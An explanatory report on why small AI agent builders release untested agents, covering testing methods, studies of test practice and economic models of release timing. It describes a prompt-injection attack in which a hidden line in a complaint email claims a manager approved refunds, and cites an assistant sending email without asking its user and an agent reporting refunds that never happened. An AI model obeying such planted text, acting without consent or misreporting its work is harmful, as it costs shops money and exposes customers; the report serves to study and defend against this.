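# Why small AI agent builders release before testing, and whether competition makes it worse

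## Small agent builders and what testing before release involves

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, sending messages or editing files. Large technology companies build agents, and so do individuals and firms of a few people. These small builders have little money and few users, and they usually run their agents on a model that a larger company trained. They often release first and look for faults afterwards. A common explanation, which may be right, is that a builder who stops to test loses the market to a competitor who does not. But a builder can also skip testing for reasons unrelated to competition.

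An imaginary three-person company sells an agent by subscription to twenty online shops. When a shop's customer writes to complain that a parcel never came, the agent reads the email, looks up the order, and then pays a refund, refuses one, or passes the case to a person. None of the three founders has worked in security.

### What the refund agent consists of

The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to act at its own discretion. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the components as a model, tools and instructions, and gives refund approval as an example of work suited to agents. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang,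 Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds memory and planning to these components.

The refund agent's model belongs to a supplier. The company sends it text over the internet and gets text back. The instructions are a page or two of plain English that state the shop's policy, such as allowing the agent to refund up to $100 within 30 days of delivery. The tools are small programs that look up an order, pay a refund or send an email. Permissions limit what the agent can do with those tools. For example, the shop's payment system might let it refund any order in any amount, or only orders placed by the person who wrote in. Memory holds earlier messages, so the agent can use a customer's first email to understand the second.

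These parts run in a loop. The software sends the model the instructions, the email and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to look up order 4417. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. The founders don't have to write the code for this loop themselves, because free toolkits called agent frameworks provide it. Wang and colleagues found that two of the best known, LangChain and CrewAI, lower the technical barrier for beginners.

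Permissions deserve more attention than they tend to get in a prototype. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit group that ranks software security risks, moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. The term refers to the tools, credentials and access that a builder has given the agent. Only a quarter of the ranking was based on 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest on practitioners' judgement, so the list mostly reflects what experts worry about.

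### Why its failures are actions

If a chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy, the reader can check the answer, but an agent that misapplies the policy pays out the shop's money. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Some of these changes are harder to undo than others. For example, the shop may recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot recall an email.

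Two reports from August 2026 in the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* entry show failures of this kind in a personal assistant. One user reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her first. The message was harmless, but she still disconnected her email. Another user disconnected her Google account and received a summary of her emails three hours later, because revoking the assistant's access had not erased the copies in its memory.

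An agent with tools can do damage through wrong answers as well as through its actions. Fortune reported that wrong answers from the customer support AI of Anysphere, the startup behind the coding assistant Cursor, set off a wave of cancellations in 2025.

The word "safety" therefore covers security flaws that an attacker can exploit, harmful actions that nobody intended, and unreliability, such as granting a claim on Monday and refusing an identical one on Tuesday. Evidence about one may not apply to the others. The refund agent might handle honest mail almost perfectly and still follow an instruction that a thief hid in an email. Figures on how fast software firms fix vulnerabilities are also weak evidence of how often a model misreads a refund policy.

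### Four kinds of testing

**Ordinary software tests** run a piece of code on a known input and check the result. The founders can confirm that the refund tool rejects negative amounts and does not pay twice when the payment service is slow to respond. The model is harder to test this way because its replies vary from run to run. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, handle this by "mocking", which means replacing the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply and checking what the surrounding software does with it.

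With mocking, the founders can run an especially useful test in which they script a reply requesting a $5,000 refund and confirm that the software blocks it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) treats such tests as more specific to agents than ordinary ones, because the failure is an action that crosses a boundary and not just a function that returns the wrong value. A limit enforced in code holds whatever the model outputs. A scripted reply can't show whether the real model would have requested the $5,000, or whether it would refuse a widow's legitimate claim for $40.

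**Task evaluations** run the real model on repeatable cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that trains the Claude models, describes a refund case much like this one. Automatic checks test whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and closed the ticket, while a second model grades the tone of the conversation. The guide distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent can write that the refund has gone through when the shop's database contains no refund, so a good evaluation checks the database.

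An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so passing a test once proves little about its reliability. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). Even if the refund agent had a 99% chance of handling each email correctly, it would have only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 emails without a mistake.

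The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A team of three can manage that many, and they are enough to reveal a large drop in quality but too few to rule out an uncommon fault. An agent that mishandles 6% of emails would pass 50 independent tasks in a row about one time in twenty, and at 1,000 emails a month it would make about 60 mistakes. The choice of tasks also matters, because an agent that refunds everybody would pass every test if all the test cases deserved a refund.

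Evaluations can be faulty, even at a company with staff dedicated to them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. After researchers corrected grading errors and unclear tasks, and ran the model in less restrictive scaffolding, it scored 95%.

**Red-teaming** is testing by people or programs that deliberately try to make the agent fail or do harm. The obvious attack on the refund agent is prompt injection, in which a thief plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction and obeys. The thief doesn't need to break in, because the agent's job is to read email from strangers. For example, the thief might send a complaint about a broken lamp and add a line in white type claiming that a manager has approved a refund for the customer's last ten orders.

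Testers who read only the agent's replies can miss such an attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool. The agent passes a red-team test for harmful text but fails one for harmful actions.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which testers first define what the attacker can do and wants. For the refund agent, the attacker can send emails and attachments and wants money or other customers' addresses. Next, a model generates attacks in bulk, and human specialists try the schemes that automated tools miss, such as a fraud spread over several messages. The testers read the record of every tool call as well as the final replies. Each attack that works becomes a permanent test that later versions must pass.

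The expensive part of testing is the work done by people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes red-teaming as still largely manual, costly and hard to scale. A clean result shows only that these testers found no way in during the time they had. Testers looking for ways to steal through the agent may also miss ordinary errors, such as refunding an honest customer twice.

**Staged release** gradually exposes the agent to real use. In shadow mode, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) places after red-teaming, the agent receives real inputs but the software blocks its actions. The founders could compare the refunds it would have paid with those the shop's staff paid. After that, the agent might propose refunds for a person to approve, and later pay small ones without approval. OpenAI advises keeping human oversight of large refunds and other high-stakes actions until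 the builder has grounds for confidence in the agent.

Real customers write things that no test author thought of. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) supports limited rollouts for this reason, as long as the organisation sets the criteria for stopping in advance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that modify themselves, lists what a trial can restrict: the share of requests, the users, the tools, the number of tool calls, the data and the budget. It also requires someone to have explicit authority to stop the trial.

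This last requirement separates a staged release from a merely small one. Any release by a company with twenty customers reaches few users, so it counts as staged only if the company restricts the agent, monitors it and has decided what would lead it to halt the release.

Instinct shows the value and the drawbacks of trying an agent on a limited group. It launched through an invitation-only trial, according to SiliconANGLE, and its operator changed it to prevent some actions after early users complained. The agent had already used those users' email by the time they complained. A small trial is also a poor test of security, since thieves have little reason to study an agent that few people use.

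### Fixed cost, runway and externality

Suppose a reasonable testing programme, with an evaluation set, a week of outside red-teaming and a supervised trial, would cost the founders $30,000. (The figures in this example are invented.) Most of the cost is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how many users the product has. The red team must try the same attacks whether the agent serves twenty shops or two thousand. The programme costs $1,500 per shop when spread over twenty shops, but $15 per shop when spread over two thousand.

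Testing is a fixed cost, but the company pays some of it again each time it changes the agent. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that changes to an agent's prompts, model or interfaces can affect behaviour that its developers had already accepted. If the founders reword the refund policy or move to a newer model, the old results are no longer enough to show that the agent behaves acceptably. Running a chosen subset of the tests, the approach that *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) studies, makes each repetition cheaper but does not eliminate the cost.

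Runway is the time a company can keep operating before its money runs out. With $240,000 in the bank and losses of $40,000 a month, the founders have six months. The testing programme would use up about three weeks of that. They could save the fee by doing the work themselves, but the same three people also write the software and find the customers, so during a month of testing the company would earn little and still have to pay its bills. Anthropic observes that the costs of evaluations are visible at the start while the benefits accumulate later, and a company with six months left may close before it sees those benefits.

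An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who took no part in a transaction. Here, the transaction is between the founders and the shop. If the agent wrongly refunds $80, the shop loses the money, but as a party to the deal it can complain, cancel or ask for compensation. If a planted instruction makes the agent send a customer's home address to a stranger, the harm falls on the customer, who never bought the agent and may not know it exists.

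Suppose, for example, that testing costs $30,000 and lowers the chance of one serious failure by ten percentage points, and that such a failure would cost the company $100,000 in lost business and other people $400,000. Testing would then save the company $10,000 on average, which is less than the company would spend on it. The average saving for everyone, including the company, would be $50,000, so testing would be worth the money overall even though the company would lose by paying for it.

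### Three causes of an untested release

By that calculation, a company that doesn't pay for the harm has enough reason to skip the tests, even if it has plenty of money and no competitors.

If the obstacle is lack of money, the founders would gain overall from testing, perhaps because a single scandal would put them out of business, but they cannot find $30,000 or spare the weeks. If the obstacle is competition, they have the money and would test if they were alone in the market, but another company is about to offer the same shops a similar agent, and a month's delay would lose them half their prospective customers.

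One way to separate the causes is to change one circumstance at a time. If a $30,000 grant leads the founders to test, lack of money was the obstacle. If they test once the rival withdraws or has to wait as long as they do, competition was the obstacle. If they test only after a court or a contract makes them pay for leaked addresses, they had skipped testing because the harm fell on others.

In all three cases, an outsider sees only an untested agent on sale. A builder with little money and no rivals might also release an agent untested, so even a large number of untested agents does not show that competition is to blame. Showing that would require comparing builders with similar funds and similar exposure to the cost of harm but different numbers of rivals.

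The causes can also worsen one another. When a rival cuts its prices, the founders run out of money sooner. Competition has then partly caused the shortage, even though a grant would relieve it.

Competition can also encourage testing. Anthropic argues that when a better model comes out, teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while competitors that have them can upgrade in days. Anthropic bases this on experience and gives no figures, and as a seller of models it gains when customers upgrade quickly. Still, the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it gives a builder in a crowded market a selfish reason to write task evaluations, but much less reason to pay for red-teaming, which brings no comparable head start.

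## What small builders test before release

Nobody has counted how many small builders release agents without testing them. The closest evidence comes from open-source projects, whose tests are public, and from surveys and interviews with people who build agents for a living. Most of these builders test something, but few test how the agent responds to an attack. It is much harder to tell whether small builders test less than large ones.

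### Tests in public repositories

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, from September 2026, covers 157 open-source agent projects published on GitHub. The researchers searched for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", added projects from curated lists, and kept those with at least 100 stars in May 2026. Users star a project to bookmark it, so stars roughly indicate popularity. Each project also had to use a language model, include a program that runs, and let the model take at least one kind of action, such as editing a file. Nearly half of the projects are agents that write or maintain software, and 31 are personal assistants.

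Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They could record a practice only if they could point to evidence of it in the repository. A project could fall into several categories.

| Tests found in the repository | Projects (of 157) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or material resembling red-teaming | 78 | 49.7% |
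| Tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or other adversarial input | 8 | 5.1% |

The security tests in the second row mostly check barriers. The project browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests confirming that the agent cannot visit a forbidden site and that the software removes password fields from what the model sees. An adversarial test asks what the agent does when a page or a message tries to mislead it. (A jailbreak is a prompt that talks a model out of its restrictions.)

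Even eight may be an overcount. One of the eight projects, oh-my-claudecode, was included because it tests that the software rejects malformed file paths and assembles its prompts in a fixed order. These tests are sensible, but a program can pass them without any model ever reading a hostile page.

Adversarial tests were also missing where they would have been most useful. In 45 projects, the reviewers saw a route by which text from a web page, file or tool could influence a later command or disclosure of data. Of these projects, 44 (97.8%), including Browser-use, had no adversarial tests. The researchers treat these routes as places to inspect and do not claim that an attacker could exploit each one.

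More projects had safeguards than had security tests. The model could run commands on the host computer in 148 projects, and 137 of those had some form of approval or authorisation control. Only 95 projects in the whole sample had security tests, so at least 42 of the 137 had a control but no security test. The refund company would be in the same position if its founders set the $100 limit in code and never tested it.

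These counts could overstate or understate how much testing builders do. A test file shows that somebody wrote a test, but the reviewers did not measure whether it would catch a fault. They also did not calculate how often two reviewers agreed, which matters when a category contains only eight projects. Companies can also test in private. The sample includes OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's DeepResearch, and their owners may have run adversarial tests that are not in the repositories.

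The sample mixes hobbyists with some of the world's largest companies and leaves out obscure prototypes and products whose code is private, so 5.1% is not the share of small builders who test against attackers. The refund company's agent probably wouldn't be in this sample or any other public one. Such tests are rare even in popular projects that many people look at, and they are probably no more common in obscure ones, but nobody has checked.

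### How much of the code the tests reach

A repository can contain hundreds of tests that miss the parts most likely to fail. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, ran the existing tests of ten popular agents to see how much of each agent they exercised. Each agent had at least 10,000 stars, a recent release and a set of tests that the researchers could run. The last condition excluded projects without working tests, so agents in general are probably less well tested than the results suggest.

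The researchers used two main measures, line coverage and mutation score. Line coverage is the share of lines of code that run at least once during the tests, whether or not a test checks the result. For the mutation score, the researchers planted small faults in the code and counted how many made a test fail. In the refund agent, a planted fault might change "refuse if the amount is over $100" to "refuse if the amount is under $100". A test that runs this line without checking the decision would raise line coverage but miss the fault.

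On average, the tests ran 49% of the lines in the ten agents. Xiong and colleagues looked closely at code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that would handle the refund agent's request to pay $80. The tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the faults planted there.

The researchers sampled 700 decision points in this code and found that half had no test for any outcome. Tests covered every outcome for 15 of the 30 decisions that enforced a policy, but for only 9 of the 51 that handled recovery from errors. If the founders tested like these developers, they might well confirm that the software refuses a $5,000 refund but never test what it does when the payment service fails halfway through an $80 one.

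The researchers then built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the agents, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted their paper. The neglected code contained real faults, but the count does not show how many could have hurt a user.

Results varied widely around the average. Tests caught 71% of the planted faults in Kimi Code, a coding agent, and less than 4% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research. The number of tests did not reliably indicate how many faults they would catch. OpenHands had 2,646 tests, which caught 42% of its planted faults, while Kimi Code had only 595 tests for a slightly smaller codebase. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable testing tools, including mock models and local servers that stand in for outside services.

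Such equipment takes skilled staff time to build, but a rich owner doesn't guarantee thorough tests. Neither of the agents at the two ends of the range comes from a small firm. RD-Agent is a Microsoft project, and Kimi Code comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trains its own models. Ten agents are too few to show how testing varies with a builder's size.

### Human checks and narrow limits

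Test files don't show the testing people do by hand, and they do a lot of it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 respondents whose agents were in regular use or in a pilot. The best-known result is that 74% relied on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users judge whether the agent's output is correct.

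Only 31 people answered the question, so that percentage represents about 23 of them. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% used a second model as a judge while 42% used fixed rules. The figure therefore shows that most of these respondents had people check the agent's work, but not that people did most of the checking.

Human evaluation, as Pan and colleagues count it, also covers both testing before launch, such as an expert grading a hundred trial answers, and supervision in daily use, such as an engineer approving each of the agent's suggestions. A respondent in the 74% may therefore have tested very little before release.

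Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of evaluation tasks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring the agent in use, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. These methods all require users, so to a large extent these teams released first and learned afterwards.

But they limited what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the organisation's own employees. Some interviewed teams let an agent read data but not change it. Others ran it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. Several said they began with internal users because errors there were less serious and help was nearby. An untested agent that can only draft a report for an engineer is much less risky than one that can pay out money.

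The refund company would find these arrangements harder to copy. It has no large workforce to serve as first users, and its customers are other businesses. It could ask the shops' staff to approve every refund, but that would use up some of the labour the shops bought the agent to save. A small builder selling to outsiders therefore has a greater need to test before release.

Most of the interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and assumed that limiting what the agent could do would protect against attackers. That fits the scarcity of adversarial tests in public repositories. Putting security second may be reasonable for an internal tool that only employees can reach, but 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

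Pan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, conferences and an online course, and they advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams they studied ranged from startups to global companies, and they do not report how the startups' answers differed.

### Test results that change nothing

A builder may run an evaluation and then find no use for the results. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 about how they evaluated products built on language models. The products included chatbots, summarisers and document search, so not all were agents in the sense used here. Twelve practitioners described starting with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged it by feel. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into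 improvements.

Test results don't always show a team what to fix. A tester told a team of fewer than five people that its training chatbot sounded patronising. The team accepted the complaint but could not tell whether to change the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. A precise score can be just as hard to act on. A designer at a small organisation that builds municipal services said that a score of 4.6 out of ten leaves a team stuck if it doesn't know the cause. In a product with a prompt, a model, a search component and a dozen settings, a low score may come from any of them or from a combination.

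The refund company's founders could run into this within a week. Suppose the agent handles 44 of 50 test emails correctly, then 39 after they change the model. The new model may be worse at reading policy, the old instructions may not suit it, or it may call the order-lookup tool in a way the software can't handle. The founders could probably find the cause from the full record of each run, but that takes experience none of them has.

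This obstacle is a shortage of know-how, which makes testing less valuable for everyone who lacks it. It does not fit neatly under lack of money, rivalry or harm to others. A $30,000 grant would help if the founders spent it on a person who could interpret the results, but a larger set of test emails might only give them a more precise score that they still could not explain.

Larger firms have this problem too. In these interviews, a data scientist at an organisation with more than 500 employees said that when findings arrived late, colleagues decided to release the product and deal with the problems afterwards. An interviewee at another organisation of that size described teams that launched without evaluating. By contrast, a designer at an organisation of fewer than five people ran the same prompts for each character in a creative-writing assistant and scored the outputs out of ten in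 a large spreadsheet.

Van der Maden and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% of the Microsoft teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft was not short of money, so a lack of money cannot fully explain weak testing.

### Startups and survival pressure

Research supports the claim that small companies test less because they are struggling to survive, but there is less evidence than the claim's frequent repetition suggests. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work, which includes work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, less priority than building and releasing products.

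The review cites six studies and concludes that startups have more difficulty than large technology companies in securing support for this work. In one of the studies, Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners in small businesses and startups recognised the importance of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive and the speed of development left them little opportunity to do so. Larger companies had teams for this.

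Six studies out of 161 are a narrow base, and most of the 161 concern older systems that make predictions, such as credit scores, rather than agents or other generative AI. Interviews were the main method, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. A company that has no time to check a hiring model for bias may well have no time to test an agent for prompt injection, but the tasks require different skills and budgets.

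"Survival pressure" also covers both lack of money and competition. An interviewer who records only that a company was under pressure cannot tell whether its founder was worried about running out of money or about a competitor's launch.

Large companies also face pressure. According to a review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners in many studies had to fit their evaluations into product teams' timetables, and managers resisted when the work would delay a launch. The review also describes companies that put more into evaluation once customers asked for it or new regulation approached. Those companies presumably already had the means but lacked a reason to use them.

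### What founders said about their reasons

Two older interview studies, both from before the current generation of agents, give more detail about small companies. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) is based on interviews with 17 people, most of them at startups. It is probably one of the six studies behind the review's conclusion, so it should not count as separate confirmation. It is useful because its individual cases come closer to distinguishing the causes than any of the percentages do.

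Lack of money constrained a pet-care startup with fewer than 15 employees. Whenever it retrained its model on new videos of dogs, the model's performance could drop unpredictably. A common remedy is to train the model several times and keep the best version. Only one company in the study, which was well funded and publicly listed, did this, and the startup said it could not afford to. Free credit from Google's cloud service did let the startup keep complete records of every version of its model and data, which few other companies managed.

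This resembles the grant experiment in the previous section, since the company followed the good practice once somebody else paid for it. It is one company's account of its own behaviour, and the practice was record-keeping, not testing. Still, competition does not easily explain the change, because the credit did not alter the position of the startup's rivals.

At one healthcare startup, the harm from undetected errors would fall on others. Its chief operating officer considered such errors in the company's diagnostic model low risk, because a bad outcome would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. The patient or an insurer would presumably pay the difference. Hopkins and Booth remark that the patient might disagree about the risk.

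Two language-learning startups found that users wanted translations at least as good as Google Translate's. Neither had enough data and money to meet that standard, so both limited what their products would do. Comparison with a powerful competitor raised the quality that users demanded, at least in the part of the product they could judge. Neither company is reported to have cut its testing to keep up.

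Several interviewees also weighed thorough in-house testing against relying on users to report faults. User feedback was much cheaper and showed which errors mattered to people, but mistakes lost the company its users' trust. Even a company with no competitors could release early to get this cheaper feedback, provided its users would forgive a few errors. None of the 17 had an effective way to evaluate fairness, and an individual user can seldom see unfairness.

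For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage startups in the United States. Many of the entrepreneurs valued careful, scientific methods, but the investors and clients they depended on often lacked the knowledge to appreciate these methods or cared more about business results. A founder in that position gets little credit for testing, even without competitors.

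Competition did affect how these entrepreneurs advertised. They complained about other startups that called ordinary software "AI", and admitted doing the same, since outsiders had no objective way to check anyone's technology. Still, they said they tried to keep their internal work rigorous even while exaggerating in their marketing. If that is accurate, competition did not make their methods worse, but they had an obvious interest in saying so, and their interviews are not enough to confirm it.

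The same caution applies to founders who blame competition for skipped tests, because competition is a more comfortable explanation than indifference to harming other people. Interviews often reveal reasons that researchers had not thought of, such as test results that nobody can interpret, but they are a poor way to measure how much each reason contributed.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies uses the same measure of testing for small and large builders. The closest comparison by size is between the listed company and the pet-care startup, and it rests on two interviews. None of the studies records how many competitors a builder faces, so there is no comparison by level of competition.

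Researchers could do a better study using public repositories. They could record who owns each project, how many people work on it, whether it has funding, and how many similar projects appeared in the same months. They could then check whether projects in crowded categories have weaker tests than equally well-funded projects in less crowded ones. Line coverage and mutation scores would suit this comparison better than a count of test files, because they measure how much of the code the tests run and how many deliberately introduced bugs they catch.

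Only eight of the 157 projects in the existing sample had adversarial tests, too few to show whether small builders run them less often than large ones. If small builders had half of all the projects but only two of those eight, they would appear to run adversarial tests a third as often as large builders. But a gap at least that wide would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time, even if size made no difference. The 95 projects with security tests would support a firmer comparison, as long as the researchers could also find out how much money each builder had.

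## Why releasing early and repairing later can pay

A builder may release an untested agent after careful thought, because skipping the tests can be more profitable and sometimes benefits customers too. Since at least 1980, researchers have modelled when a firm should stop testing its software and release it. Much of their reasoning applies to agents, but it depends on the firm being able to repair its mistakes after release.

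### One builder's calculation

Testing pays for the builder if

(p0 − p1) × L > c + d × T

Here p0 is the chance of a serious failure without testing, and p1 is the chance with it. L is what such a failure would cost the builder, c is the cost of the tests, d is the cost of each month of delay, and T is the delay in months. The left side is the loss that testing prevents on average, and the right side is the total cost of the tests and the delay.

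In another invented example, testing would cut the refund company's chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4%, and a failure would cost the company $500,000. The tests cost $15,000 and take two months, and each month of delay costs $20,000. Testing would therefore save an expected $30,000 (0.06 × $500,000) but cost $55,000 ($15,000 + 2 × $20,000), so the founders do better by releasing now.

Most of that cost is the delay. Even if a donor paid for all the testing, the founders would lose $40,000 by waiting and gain only $30,000. A grant would change their minds only if it also made up for the lost time. Faster testing would help more. Even at the full price of $15,000, the tests would be worth running if they delayed the release by less than about three weeks.

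Competition, lack of money and unpaid harm affect different parts of the calculation. Suppose $15,000 of the monthly cost of delay comes from shops that would sign with a rival. Without the rival, each month of delay would cost only $5,000, the total cost would fall to $25,000, and the founders would test. Lack of money can make c unaffordable and can also raise d. L excludes any harm the company never has to pay for.

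The benefit also depends on how well the founders can act on the test results. Most of the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble doing this. If the founders had as much trouble, and testing cut the chance of failure only from 10% to 8%, the benefit would fall to $10,000.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to analyze how long an AI lab should hold back a new model. As the lab loses more by delaying, the best waiting period shortens in steps. A small increase in that loss may therefore change nothing, while the next small increase removes a whole block of waiting time. This means testing need not decline gradually, even if the loss from delay rises gradually. The best waiting period is longer when the new model is a bigger jump in capabilities.

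### How a short runway changes the answer

*Market failure of secure software*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, lists reasons why vendors have little incentive to make software secure. The first is that cash starts to come in only when the product ships. If a company has only a few months' money, a delay leaves it less time to find customers.

Suppose the refund company has enough money for six months, must sign a certain number of shops before the money runs out, and would have to close after a serious failure. It has a 40% chance of signing enough shops if it releases now, and a 20% chance if it waits two months to test. Releasing untested carries a 10% risk of a serious failure, so the company has a 36% chance of survival (0.40 × 0.90). Testing first lowers that risk to 4% but nearly halves the company's chance of survival, to 19% (0.20 × 0.96).

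If the same company has enough money to last two years, a two-month delay hardly matters. Its chance of signing enough shops is 60% if it releases now and 58% if it waits. Its chance of surviving is 54% if it releases untested and about 56% if it tests first, so testing is slightly better. Only the amount of money differs from the previous case, since the quality of the tests and the number of rivals are the same.

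A short runway raises d in the inequality. If survival is worth $1 million to the founders, the two-month delay costs the poorer company $200,000, or $100,000 a month. It costs the richer one $10,000 a month.

A short runway also makes the founders more willing to gamble, because a serious failure matters to them only if the company would otherwise have survived. After a two-month delay, the poorer company has only a 20% chance of signing enough shops to survive, so cutting the risk of a serious failure by six percentage points adds just 1.2 points to its chance of survival. The same cut adds about 3.5 points for the richer company.

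### Why a patch favours early release

So far we have assumed that the founders have one chance to get the agent right, but a software company can issue a patch to repair a flaw after release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents an economic model of a firm that chooses when to release its product and how much to invest in repairing it later.

Their model starts from the fact that a patch is a fixed cost. Programmers write it once, and sending it to another customer costs almost nothing. A toaster manufacturer with a faulty switch has to pay for every repair. If replacing the switch costs $30 per toaster, fixing twenty toasters costs $600 and fixing two thousand costs $60,000.

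Testing before release is a fixed cost too, so fixed costs alone do not explain why a firm would prefer to patch. But testing delays sales to the whole market, while patching does not, and the firm loses more from that delay when the market is bigger. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) describe patching and early entry as complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. Bugs at launch do less harm to a firm that invests heavily in patching, so it can enter the market sooner.

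The firm therefore has a reason to release earlier, and with more bugs, when its market is larger. *Sell First, Fix Later* contrasts this with markets for physical goods, where market size does not affect the quality a firm chooses. With comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

The model therefore doesn't easily explain why small builders release early. With twenty customers, the refund company gets little of the advantage that makes patching attractive, so on market size alone it should release later than a large seller would. But the founders may be planning for the two thousand shops they hope to have next year. Early release makes sense if they grow as they expect, though many founders overestimate their growth.

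### Customers can lose by waiting

In the model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, contrary to the usual complaint about buggy software. The reason again appears to be market size. A monopolist's price keeps some potential customers out, and a firm with fewer customers gains less from releasing early and patching.

Delaying release can also cost the refund company's customers money. If the agent saves each of the twenty shops $1,000 a month more than the subscription costs, a two-month delay costs the shops $40,000, which the founders don't include in their calculation. Adding that loss raises the full cost of testing first from $55,000 to $95,000. Testing would then be worthwhile overall only if a serious failure did at least about $1.6 million of damage in total, compared with about $917,000 without the shops' losses.

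An untested release therefore doesn't by itself show that a market is working badly. If the likely failures are small and the agent is useful, the founders may even be releasing too late. The best release date is later when a failure would also hurt people outside the sale, such as the buyer's customers whose addresses leak, because their losses count too.

### Two firms instead of one

The 2003 version of the model adds a competitor. Arora and colleagues find that the firm offering customers the greater value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm makes up for them by letting customers use the product sooner and by investing more in patches.

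Here competition does lower quality at launch, as in the common explanation for untested agents. But the monopolist was releasing too late, so releasing somewhat earlier is an improvement. Competition could move the release closer to the best date for society or make it too early, and an earlier release alone doesn't show which has happened.

This result may also not apply to the refund company. The result is about the competitor with the more valuable product, which can afford to support that product well. A three-person company competing with a large one could feel the same pressure to launch but lack the staff to make repairs.

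Even with competitors, some models don't produce a rush. In *Don't Hurry, Be Happy! The Bright Side of Late Product Release*, Harutyunyan and Narasimhan show that the usual argument against releasing late, that some customers will buy from a competitor rather than wait, can fail when the market changes over time and customers think ahead.

### Testing that continues after release

A firm can also release early and carry on testing. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, write the total cost of such a project as

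E = E_d + v(S − P) + w × [ρ/(λ + ρ)] × [n(R) − n(S)] + w × n(S) + g(R)

E_d is the cost of writing the software. Testing runs from time P to time S and costs v per month. The firm releases the software at time R, and n is the number of bugs left at a given time. Testers find bugs at the rate λ. After release, users also find bugs, at a lower rate ρ, so while testing continues they find a fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) of the bugs discovered. Each bug that a user finds costs the firm w in repairs and lost reputation, and the firm also expects to pay w for each bug left when testing ends. The last term, g(R), is the cost of releasing late, which grows faster the longer the firm waits.

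The equation implies that the firm should stop testing when the monthly saving from finding bugs falls to v, the monthly cost of testing. With n bugs left, testers find about λn a month, and each one found saves the firm w, so the firm should stop when n = v/(λw). Suppose testing costs $10,000 a month and λ is 0.5 per month. If a bug in the field costs $2,000, the firm should stop when ten bugs are left. If it costs $20,000, the firm should continue until one is left.

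Roy and Bagchi show that in the cheapest plan, testing always continues after release, because delaying the release is expensive. The more a bug in the field costs compared with testing, the later the firm should release.

Having few users makes early release cheaper in this model, because testers who keep working after release find most of the remaining bugs before users do. If users find bugs at a tenth of the testers' rate, they find only one in eleven of the bugs found after release. The advantage disappears if testers stop work at release, because only users are then left to find bugs.

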